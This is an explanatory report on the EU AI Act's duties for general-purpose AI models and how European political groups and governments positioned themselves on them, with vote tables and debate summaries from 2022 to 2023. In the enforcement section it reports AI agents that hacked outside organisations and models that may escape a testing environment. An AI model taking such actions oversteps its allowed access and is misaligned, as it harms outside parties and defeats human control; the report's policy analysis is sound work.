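# Which European political coalitions support binding obligations on general-purpose AI models

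## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models, and who decides

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's main AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021 and says it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning tools with a particular use, and grades them by how dangerous that use is. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and then high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams.

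One chapter instead places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, regardless of how others later use them. These are the large models behind products like ChatGPT and Gemini. They can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Commission's proposal had no such chapter. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, added it during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service.

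Parties have argued over that chapter ever since, and the EU has already amended the Act once, in July 2026. The votes are easier to interpret if you know what the duties are and what members were voting on.

### Which models the duties cover

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The full definition is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Because the definition is vague, the Commission added a numerical threshold in its guidelines. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the guidelines cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations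 (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) to train.

The same duties apply to companies that offer their models in the EU whether they are based in France, California or China. A company that modifies someone else's model usually has far fewer duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats such companies as providers of a new model only in exceptional cases.

The Act places heavier duties on models with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as models improve, and a model at the frontier in 2024 may no longer meet it by 2026.

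Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. The text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the lower line. A common rule of thumb shows what that means in practice. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

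6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

Such a model is just over the line.

The presumption starts a procedure, which the European Commission's *Article 52* lays out:

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Notice can therefore fall due before training ends.
2. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size.
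3. If the Commission finds the argument too thin, the model keeps its classification.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish the list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

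Article 51 instructs the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when technology makes that necessary. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission writes itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects in time. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption from every model between the current threshold and the new one, and no party would have to vote for it. Opponents in the Parliament could stop the change only with a majority of all its members, including those absent.

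### What every provider owes

Article 53 gives providers four duties. The first is to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. An annex lists the minimum contents: the model's architecture and number of parameters, its design choices, where its training data came from and how the provider selected it, the compute used, and known or estimated energy consumption. Providers do not have to publish any of this.

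The second duty is to give information about the model to downstream developers, the companies that build it into their own products. A firm that sells a recruitment tool, for example, has its own legal duties, which it cannot meet without knowing what the underlying model can and cannot do.

The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The fourth duty is to publish a summary of the training content that is "sufficiently detailed", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 53*, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

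Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. Developers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The four duties are mostly paperwork. A company could meet all of them with a dangerous model, provided that it described the model accurately and respected copyright. That helps explain why so many different politicians have accepted them. The copyright policy and the training summary appeal to publishers and musicians, and the information for downstream companies appeals to European firms that buy models from American ones.

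### What systemic-risk providers owe on top

Article 55 is where the Act asks companies to do something about danger. It contains four further duties.

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
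- **Incident reporting.** It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

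The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks: nuclear, chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control.

The duties in Article 55 are binding, but the article does not specify how much risk is too much, how often to test, or who should do the testing. Two kinds of document can supply that detail. The first is a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested a standard for these models as of October 2026. The second is the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025, which contains much of the practical content of the duties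 but which no parliament voted on. Providers that do not sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Act may also have a gap in its coverage. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models still in that phase. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from "development", and the Article 2 exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could reply that an escape is not real-world testing, because the Act defines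 such testing as something a developer sets up on purpose. Its case would be weaker if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe.

### Dates, powers and fines

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to investigate and fine providers only since 2 August 2026. For the first year, providers who ignored their duties under it faced no immediate investigation or fine. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness notes.

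| Date | What began or begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. National authorities can ask it to act but cannot enforce these rules against a model provider themselves. According to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the evaluation can extend to source code and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any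 government has claimed over frontier AI. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and downstream developers can lodge complaints.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider for breaching its duties, and also for intentionally or negligently giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

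The AI Office began to use its powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026 and adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. On 11 September, asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The parties' disagreements now have greater practical consequences, because nobody could enforce the rules before August 2026.

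### The political groups, from left to right

Members of the European Parliament sit by political group, an alliance of national parties with broadly similar views, and not by country. The groups since the election of June 2024 are these:

| Group | Outlook | Some member parties |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | Socialist, left-populist | France Unbowed, Germany's Die Linke, Italy's Five Star Movement |
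| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green, regionalist | The German Greens, the French Ecologists |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | Germany's SPD, Spain's PSOE, Italy's Democratic Party |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | Emmanuel Macron's Renaissance, the Dutch VVD, Germany's FDP |
| European People's Party | Centre-right, Christian Democrat | Germany's CDU and CSU, Spain's People's Party, Forza Italia |
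| European Conservatives and Reformists | National-conservative | Brothers of Italy, Poland's Law and Justice |
| Patriots for Europe | Nationalist, Eurosceptic | France's National Rally, Hungary's Fidesz, Italy's Lega, Spain's Vox |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Hard-right nationalist | Alternative for Germany |

A few dozen members belong to no group.

The first six groups had the same names when the Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. The only group to their right was then Identity and Democracy, which included National Rally, Lega and Alternative for Germany. It expelled Alternative for Germany in May 2024 and ceased to exist after the election. Most of its remaining members joined Patriots for Europe. So did Vox, previously in the European Conservatives and Reformists, the Czech party ANO, previously in the liberal Renew group, and Fidesz, which had belonged to no group since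 it left the European People's Party in 2021. Alternative for Germany became the core of Europe of Sovereign Nations.

This makes right-wing groups harder to compare over time. If Patriots for Europe votes differently in 2026 from Identity and Democracy in 2024, the parties may have changed their positions, or the group may contain different parties. Comparing national delegations is safer. The problem is smaller in the centre, though the election changed each group's share of seats and replaced many of the members.

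Groups advise their members how to vote but cannot compel them. Members usually follow the advice, but national delegations vote against their group fairly often, especially when their own government or a large domestic company has an interest in the outcome.

### How a law passes

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind, or propose amending or repealing one. A majority in the Parliament that wanted to abolish the duties on general-purpose models would therefore have to persuade the Commission to propose the change, or wait until the Commission proposed revising the Act for another reason and then seek the change through amendments.

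In the Parliament, a proposal goes first to one or more committees. One member, the rapporteur, leads the work and drafts amendments, and each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. Most of the bargaining between parties happens at this stage, out of public view. The committee then votes on a text. If enough members ask, the plenary (the full Parliament) also votes on the text before it becomes the Parliament's negotiating mandate.

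The Council prepares its own position in parallel. Negotiators from both sides then meet in trilogues, closed sessions that the Commission also attends, until they agree on a single text. The Parliament and the Council must each approve that text. At this stage the Parliament needs only a simple majority of the votes cast.

The Council needs a qualified majority, meaning the support of at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of the 27), with those states containing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Thirteen states can therefore block a law by withholding their support, and as few as four can do so if they contain more than 35 percent of the population. France, Germany and Italy together contain well over that share, but they still need a fourth government to block a law. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against because it does not count toward either threshold.

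In the Council, each government casts one vote, however many parties sit in its cabinet, and economic ministries often shape that vote more than party programmes do. Some parties supported duties on general-purpose AI models in the Parliament but resisted them in the Council.

### What a roll-call vote records

In a roll-call vote, the Parliament records by name which members voted for, voted against or abstained. Its rules require a roll call for the final vote on any legislation. Other votes, such as those on single amendments, are taken by roll call only when a political group or enough members ask. Members can correct their vote afterwards, and the minutes note the correction, but the result does not change.

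These records are the best evidence of where the parties stand, since a vote commits a politician in a way that a press release does not. But they have a serious weakness as evidence on the model duties, because the plenary usually votes on a trilogue agreement as a whole. Changing any part of it would reopen the deal with the governments. The chapter on general-purpose AI models contains only six of the AI Act's 113 articles. A member who thought the limits on police facial recognition too weak and a member who thought the entire law a burden on business would both appear as "against", and neither vote would show what the member thought of Article 55. Many members who voted in favour may have given the model chapter little thought.

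The vote on the 2026 amendment to the Act is also weak evidence of members' views on general-purpose models. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, so members had several unrelated reasons to support or oppose it. Where a group requested a roll call, votes on individual amendments are better evidence, and so are the positions that negotiators defended in the trilogues.

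## The Parliament adds duties for foundation models, 2022 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to meet the rules for high-risk systems, while the company that trained the software's underlying language model might have had no obligations. The Council tried to close this gap in 2022, and the Parliament went much further in the spring of 2023.

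### The Council's text on general-purpose AI

In May 2022 France held the Council's rotating presidency, so French officials drafted the compromises between governments. Their text contained a new definition of general-purpose AI systems. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, the definition covered software, including open-source software, for tasks such as image and speech recognition.

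Those examples come from a time before ChatGPT, when officials seem to have thought of a general-purpose system mainly as a component that another company might build into something riskier. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) gives the example of image recognition software that ends up in a system for live facial recognition.

Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022. The position added Title IA for AI systems with many possible purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. The main provision, Article 4b, covered general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk systems, but it did not apply the high-risk rules to them directly. An implementing act would later specify how the rules applied, after a detailed impact assessment.

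An implementing act is a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under the supervision of national officials, and the Parliament cannot veto it. The governments had therefore accepted that developers of general-purpose systems should have some duties, but had left the Commission and their own experts to decide most of what those duties would be.

### ChatGPT and the negotiations of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers adopted their text. The Parliament had not yet agreed on a position, so it could still react. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, led its work as co-rapporteurs. Tudorache later told the plenary that generative AI "took me by surprise and by storm".

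By mid-April 2023 the negotiators had decided to cover powerful models but not how, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023). In an open letter on "very powerful" AI that month, they told developers to keep control of the systems they were building (Tudorache, Benifei and colleagues, 2023). The shadow rapporteurs who signed it included Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune of the European People's Party, Svenja Hahn of Renew, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens, and Kosma Złotowski of the European Conservatives and Reformists. The letter shows that worry about the models extended from the Greens to the national-conservative right before the groups had settled on any article, though it did not commit the signatories to a legal text.

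The groups reached their deal on 27 April. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* reports that some members had favoured a separate law on general-purpose AI. That would have needed a new Commission proposal, with about a year left before the European elections. Adding the duties to a bill already under negotiation was much faster.

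The Socialists claimed some of the credit. S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* states that the group successfully pushed to bring systems like ChatGPT into the Act, and quotes Benifei calling ChatGPT a "wake-up call". The group's influence is hard to check because the negotiations took place in private. Given the April letter, the other groups were probably already partly persuaded.

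### What Article 28b required

Article 28b set out the new duties for foundation models, which the Parliament defined as AI models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* gives GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples. The Parliament distinguished foundation models, such as GPT-4, from general-purpose AI systems, which are roughly the products that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT.

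The text that the European Parliament adopted placed seven duties on every provider of a foundation model:

1. Identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain.
2. Use only training data that has gone through proper checks, in particular for unsuitable sources and bias.
3. Achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand why the model produces an output), corrigibility (how readily they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. The provider had to assess these through extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts.
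4. Follow standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards existed, and make the model's consumption measurable.
5. Write technical documentation and instructions that let downstream companies meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation for ten years.
6. Set up a quality management system.
7. Register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI models also had to make clear to people that they were dealing with AI, build in adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. A provider that broke the rules risked a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*.

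This list was broader than the final Act's because it had only one tier of duties. A start-up with a modest language model or a developer that released its model openly would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Under the final Act, only providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate and reduce dangers.

The first and third duties were the most demanding but also the vaguest. For example, the article left the appropriate level of predictability to be determined by future standards and the state of the art. It also didn't require an outside audit. The Parliament conceded in its explanatory text that expertise in certifying such models was lacking and that methods for third-party audits were still under development. It also stated that the duties did not amount to treating foundation models as high-risk systems.

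Much of the Parliament's justification concerned bargaining power. Many companies use a foundation model through an API, an online connection to a model that runs on the developer's computers, and cannot inspect the training data or change how the model was built. In its text, the Parliament therefore expected the developer to keep helping these customers for as long as it supplied the service, unless it handed over the model with enough information for them to manage alone. People can accept this argument even if they think the dangers of AI are exaggerated.

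In Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*, the lawyer Luke Scanlon objected to regulating the model itself, arguing that the EU was treating models as products that pass or fail a fixed inspection. Developers anywhere could already download more than 150,000 open-source models, he said, so regulators should manage risk and regulate the outcomes of use. His objection is strong against Article 28b, which had no size threshold, but weaker against duties on the handful of companies that train the largest models, because a regulator can easily find those companies and their customers cannot fix a fault in the model themselves.

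### The committee vote of 11 May 2023

The committees for the internal market and for civil liberties shared responsibility for the bill. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) gives the names behind their joint vote on the whole text:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 23 | 0 | 0 |
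| Renew Europe | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| European People's Party | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity and Democracy | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| No group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 7 | 12 |

The European Parliament announced the result as 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, but the roll call lists 83 votes in favour. The one-vote difference does not change which groups made up the coalition. The European People's Party, the Socialists and Renew supplied 63 of the votes in favour, and the Greens another 11.

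The right split largely along national lines. All four supporters in Identity and Democracy belonged to France's National Rally. The group's abstentions came from three members of Italy's Lega, one from Alternative for Germany and one from the Danish People's Party. Among the European Conservatives and Reformists, both members from Poland's Law and Justice voted in favour, the one member from Brothers of Italy abstained, and Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak economic liberal, voted against. Laura Ferrara of Italy's Five Star Movement, which then belonged to no group, also voted in favour. Her party now sits with The Left, none of whose members voted for the text in 2023.

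Did any of the 19 members who voted against or abstained do so because of the model duties? The roll call cannot answer that, but eight of the 19 spoke or submitted written statements in the plenary debate a month later, and none of them objected to Article 28b:

- Arba Kokalari, of the European People's Party, wanted the police to be able to use AI in real time against terrorists and kidnappers.
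- Andreas Schwab, of the same group, defended separate votes on exceptions for missing children and terrorism, and wanted no double regulation of medical devices.
- Andrus Ansip, of Renew, opposed a complete ban on live facial recognition.
- Dita Charanzová, of Renew, warned in general terms against banning innovation.
- Kateřina Konečná, of The Left, thought the rules on AI at work too weak.
- Cornelia Ernst, of The Left, wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and feared abuses at the EU's borders.
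- Anders Vistisen, of Identity and Democracy, worried that regulating technology companies would lead them to censor users.
- Jurzyca complained that British AI regulation cost a tenth as much as the EU's.

Jurzyca's complaint about cost could also apply to foundation models, but his example was the duty to train staff to use AI. The other 11 may have had different reasons. Still, if the model duties had driven much of the opposition, at least one of these eight would probably have mentioned them.

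### How the groups described the duties in June

When the plenary debated the bill on 13 June 2023, Tudorache said there was "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on the rules for foundation models. The debate record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), mostly supports him. Nobody attacked the duties directly, though the speakers who praised them did not all praise the same thing.

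Transparency had the widest support. Clune, speaking for the European People's Party, called it the "absolute minimum". She said that people must know when a machine has made something, and that developers of large models should share information on how they trained them. Her colleague Tom Vandenkendelaere described generative AI as an intermediate category, with extra transparency duties but below high risk. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said that the Parliament, the Council and the Commission all agreed on the need for transparency, meaning digital marks on generated images, video and text. Labelling output is a much smaller obligation than testing a model and reducing its risks throughout development.

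Fewer speakers defended those heavier duties. Tudorache argued that hoping companies would regulate themselves was not enough, and that models used by millions of small firms and hundreds of millions of people had to be safe. Benifei presented the new chapter as a way to reduce discrimination and illegal content. He said the bill responded to existing risks, in contrast to alarms about human extinction. He also warned companies that voluntary commitments made in the meantime must not replace binding rules. Petar Vitanov, who spoke for the Socialist group, spent almost his whole speech on facial recognition.

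The Greens went furthest in seeking rules for foundation models. Van Sparrentak wanted legal limits instead of self-regulation for models like ChatGPT, and binding environmental standards. Alexandra Geese compared AI rules to those for air travel. She said that in a 2022 survey, half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked who would board a plane with such odds. She then described a different danger, disinformation, in detail.

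Renew supported the duties but tried to keep them light. Hahn said the negotiators had chosen quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI and deliberately avoided bans or a high-risk label. She added that opportunity and risk always lie in the application. Her colleague Barry Andrews cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning of an existential threat, but concluded that the law should focus on a technology's intended use "and not on the technology itself". Taken literally, that principle leaves little room for Article 28b, which imposed duties on a model before anyone had chosen a use for it, but nobody in the chamber pressed the point.

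The European People's Party also showed hints of reluctance. Voss found the bill unbalanced and often driven by fear, and wanted more exemptions for small companies. Eva Maydell, who spoke for the industry committee, warned against playing "Whac-A-Mole" by "regulating the next big thing". She did not say she meant foundation models, but in June 2023 they were the obvious candidate. Henna Virkkunen, who later became the commissioner responsible for digital policy, endorsed grading AI by use and did not mention foundation models.

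Speakers further right mostly accepted regulation but said little about models. Złotowski said his group had tried to balance protection for citizens against new paperwork for companies, especially small European ones, and that Europe needed the rules as soon as possible. Elżbieta Kruk, also from Law and Justice, warned of losing control over civilisation. Carlo Fidanza of Brothers of Italy conceded that the EU might have gone too far too soon, but wanted protection for intellectual property and human dignity.

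National Rally's Philippe Olivier supported regulation but spent longer complaining that Europe had missed every technological turning point of the past thirty years. Alessandro Panza of Lega thought the EU was on the right path but feared too many rules for small firms. Fidesz, which then belonged to no political group, stated in writing that it backed every effort to create a safe framework for AI. These statements are too general to commit any of the parties to model evaluations, but they show that in 2023 most nationalist parties saw little advantage in opposing the bill outright.

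The Left complained that parts of the bill were too weak, but none of its speakers asked for stricter or looser rules on foundation models. Clare Daly told members not to believe the hype about AI, which she expected governments to use for surveillance and control.

### The separate quarrel over biometric surveillance

The main dispute in May and June was over live facial recognition in public places. In the committees, the European People's Party opposed a full ban and lost a separate vote by 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. The Left, the Greens, the Socialists and Renew had 57 members voting on the final text that day, so the ban probably had little support from groups further right. Then 26 of the 29 members from the European People's Party voted for the final text, which included the model duties.

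The group tried again in the plenary, proposing to let the police use real-time identification, with a judge's permission, to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and catch serious criminals. Vitanov accused it of weakening the committee deal, and Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether he thought it right to stab his own negotiators in the back. The European Conservative reports that the amendments came after the political groups' agreement not to table new ones collapsed, and that the plenary rejected them.

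This dispute did not split simply between left and right either. Markus Buchheit of Alternative for Germany compared the European People's Party's position to that of the Chinese Communist Party. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, said that he usually opposed EU laws but supported this one, and he rejected any biometric identification in public places. Where a party stood on AI regulation in the 2023 votes therefore depends on the issue. The European People's Party was the main opponent of the Parliament's text on facial recognition, but it had helped negotiate the duties for foundation models and defended them, though mainly as transparency rules.

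### The plenary vote of 14 June 2023

The Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives these totals but does not break them down by group. The three centre groups held roughly 420 of the 705 seats at the time, so at least about 80 of the votes in favour must have come from other members.

There is no sign of a separate plenary vote on Article 28b. The separate votes that speakers discussed the day before mostly concerned biometric identification, and the amendments that The Left promoted dealt with workers and other uses of AI. A separate vote on the article could still have taken place, because the minutes, published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), record only that members approved the amended text and refer to an annex for the itemised results.

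The vote also committed members to less than a vote on a finished law would have, because it only set the Parliament's opening position for talks with the governments. Members who disliked part of the position could hope that the Council would remove that part. Voss had already listed changes he wanted from the negotiations, such as removing overlaps with other digital laws.

Agence Europe reported that the trilogues began the same evening. The Council's Article 4b left the details to a later act, while the Parliament's Article 28b spelled out duties for every foundation model. Benifei had told the plenary the day before that keeping the Parliament's ambition on general-purpose AI would be crucial in the negotiations with the governments.

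## France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules, and the December 2023 compromise

The Parliament and the governments spent the summer of 2023 on easier parts of the bill and took up general-purpose models in October. They were already close to a compromise that would put light duties on every model and heavier ones on a few very powerful models. It nearly failed in November, when France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, turned against it. All three governments included parties whose European groups had mostly voted for Article 28b, which contained the Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models.

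### The tiered approach

The Commission seems to have raised the idea first. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, it orally suggested a "two-tier compromise solution", according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which relays a press report. Developers would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and the upper tier would carry further obligations, such as outside audits.

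Spain, which negotiated for the governments because it held the Council presidency, turned the idea into three tiers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement written jointly with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes the first two as transparency requirements for all foundation models and additional requirements for "very capable" models. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

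Spain's note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also outlined an AI Office inside the Commission. The Office could suspend a model as a last resort and would keep a register of approved outside testers. Levies on providers in the upper tiers could pay for its extra staff, but the final law did not include the levies.

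At the next trilogue, on 24 October, a deal looked close. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that the Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model, and that the stricter tier would mainly have affected non-European companies. The Parliament made its largest concession before France, Germany and Italy had published their alternative.

Spain circulated a draft on 5 November. Two days later it proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The talks broke down on 10 November. Table.Media reported that the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting together because Spain had no clear mandate from the other governments.

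France and Germany had led the objections. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss of the European People's Party, was among those who left the room. He recalls in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the chance of success that day at "maybe 0% or 10%".

### What the three governments proposed

The governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative on 18 November in a short informal document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They mainly argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. A language model that is unlikely to hurt anyone by suggesting recipes can do real damage when an employer uses it to rank job applicants, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover the employer's software. The governments therefore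 accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning the products, and wanted the law to distinguish these from the underlying models.

The three governments also objected to "un-tested norms". This was a reasonable worry, since the Parliament itself had conceded in June that expertise in certifying such models was lacking. A code of conduct is also easier to revise than a law if the first attempt works badly. Finally, they wanted European companies to compete globally in AI and feared that unnecessary paperwork would hold them back.

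In place of binding rules they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would have worked as follows:

1. Every developer would publish a model card, a description of how its model works and what it can and cannot do. The suggested contents included the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and of red-teaming (testers' attempts to make the model misbehave).
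2. An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards.
3. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.
4. Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the problem, the EU could set up sanctions later, after an impact assessment.

Only the model card was compulsory. The threat of later sanctions was weak, because creating them would probably have required a new Commission proposal and another negotiation like this one. The governments also rejected a two-tier approach, so a small start-up would have had to provide the same model card as OpenAI.

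Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* calls the joint paper a U-turn. That is fair compared with October, when a deal on tiers looked close, but the change since 2022 is smaller. The Council's Article 4b had dealt with general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, so the governments had never agreed to regulate a model regardless of its use.

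### Why downstream firms could not manage alone

The Parliament had already pointed out in June that companies renting a model cannot inspect or rebuild it. Suppose the model behind a recruitment tool rates women lower for engineering jobs. The company selling the tool can rewrite its instructions to the model or filter the answers, but it may not notice the problem until an applicant complains. The company might learn of the bias from a model card, but the model's developer would have no duty to fix it.

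During the last week of negotiations, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, called it "myopic" to place all the burdens on downstream companies, since the model's developer often has the bargaining power to dictate the contract. The joint paper's proposal does not solve this problem, because it would only have improved the flow of information to customers.

The argument does not justify putting every obligation on the developer either, because a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and the company selling the recruitment tool knows far more about recruitment. The Stanford researchers therefore wanted to divide the obligations. All commercial developers would have to disclose basic facts about their models, and those whose models had a large impact on society would also have to test them and allow independent audits.

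They went through the disclosures one by one and judged that most would cost developers very little, because the developers already had the information. Describing the sources of the training data would cost more, partly because a company might expose itself to lawsuits. But their estimates left out the cost of lawyers, which is a bigger burden for a small developer than for Google.

European businesses disagreed. Stanford CRFM notes that model developers in the trade association DigitalEurope opposed two tiers, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Most small firms buy models rather than build them. A government that wanted to help its national industry therefore had to choose which companies to help, and the joint paper favoured the few that built models.

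### The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two of those companies had unusually good access to ministers. The fullest account comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying and says the firms captured the process.

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in April 2023, had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. As a minister he had said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée.

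Aleph Alpha met 12 times with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's summer retreat in August. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the EU should regulate applications of AI, not the models themselves.

The German government later took the same position. Digital minister Volker Wissing told Reuters, as quoted by DailyAI, that Europe should "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to be in the top league.

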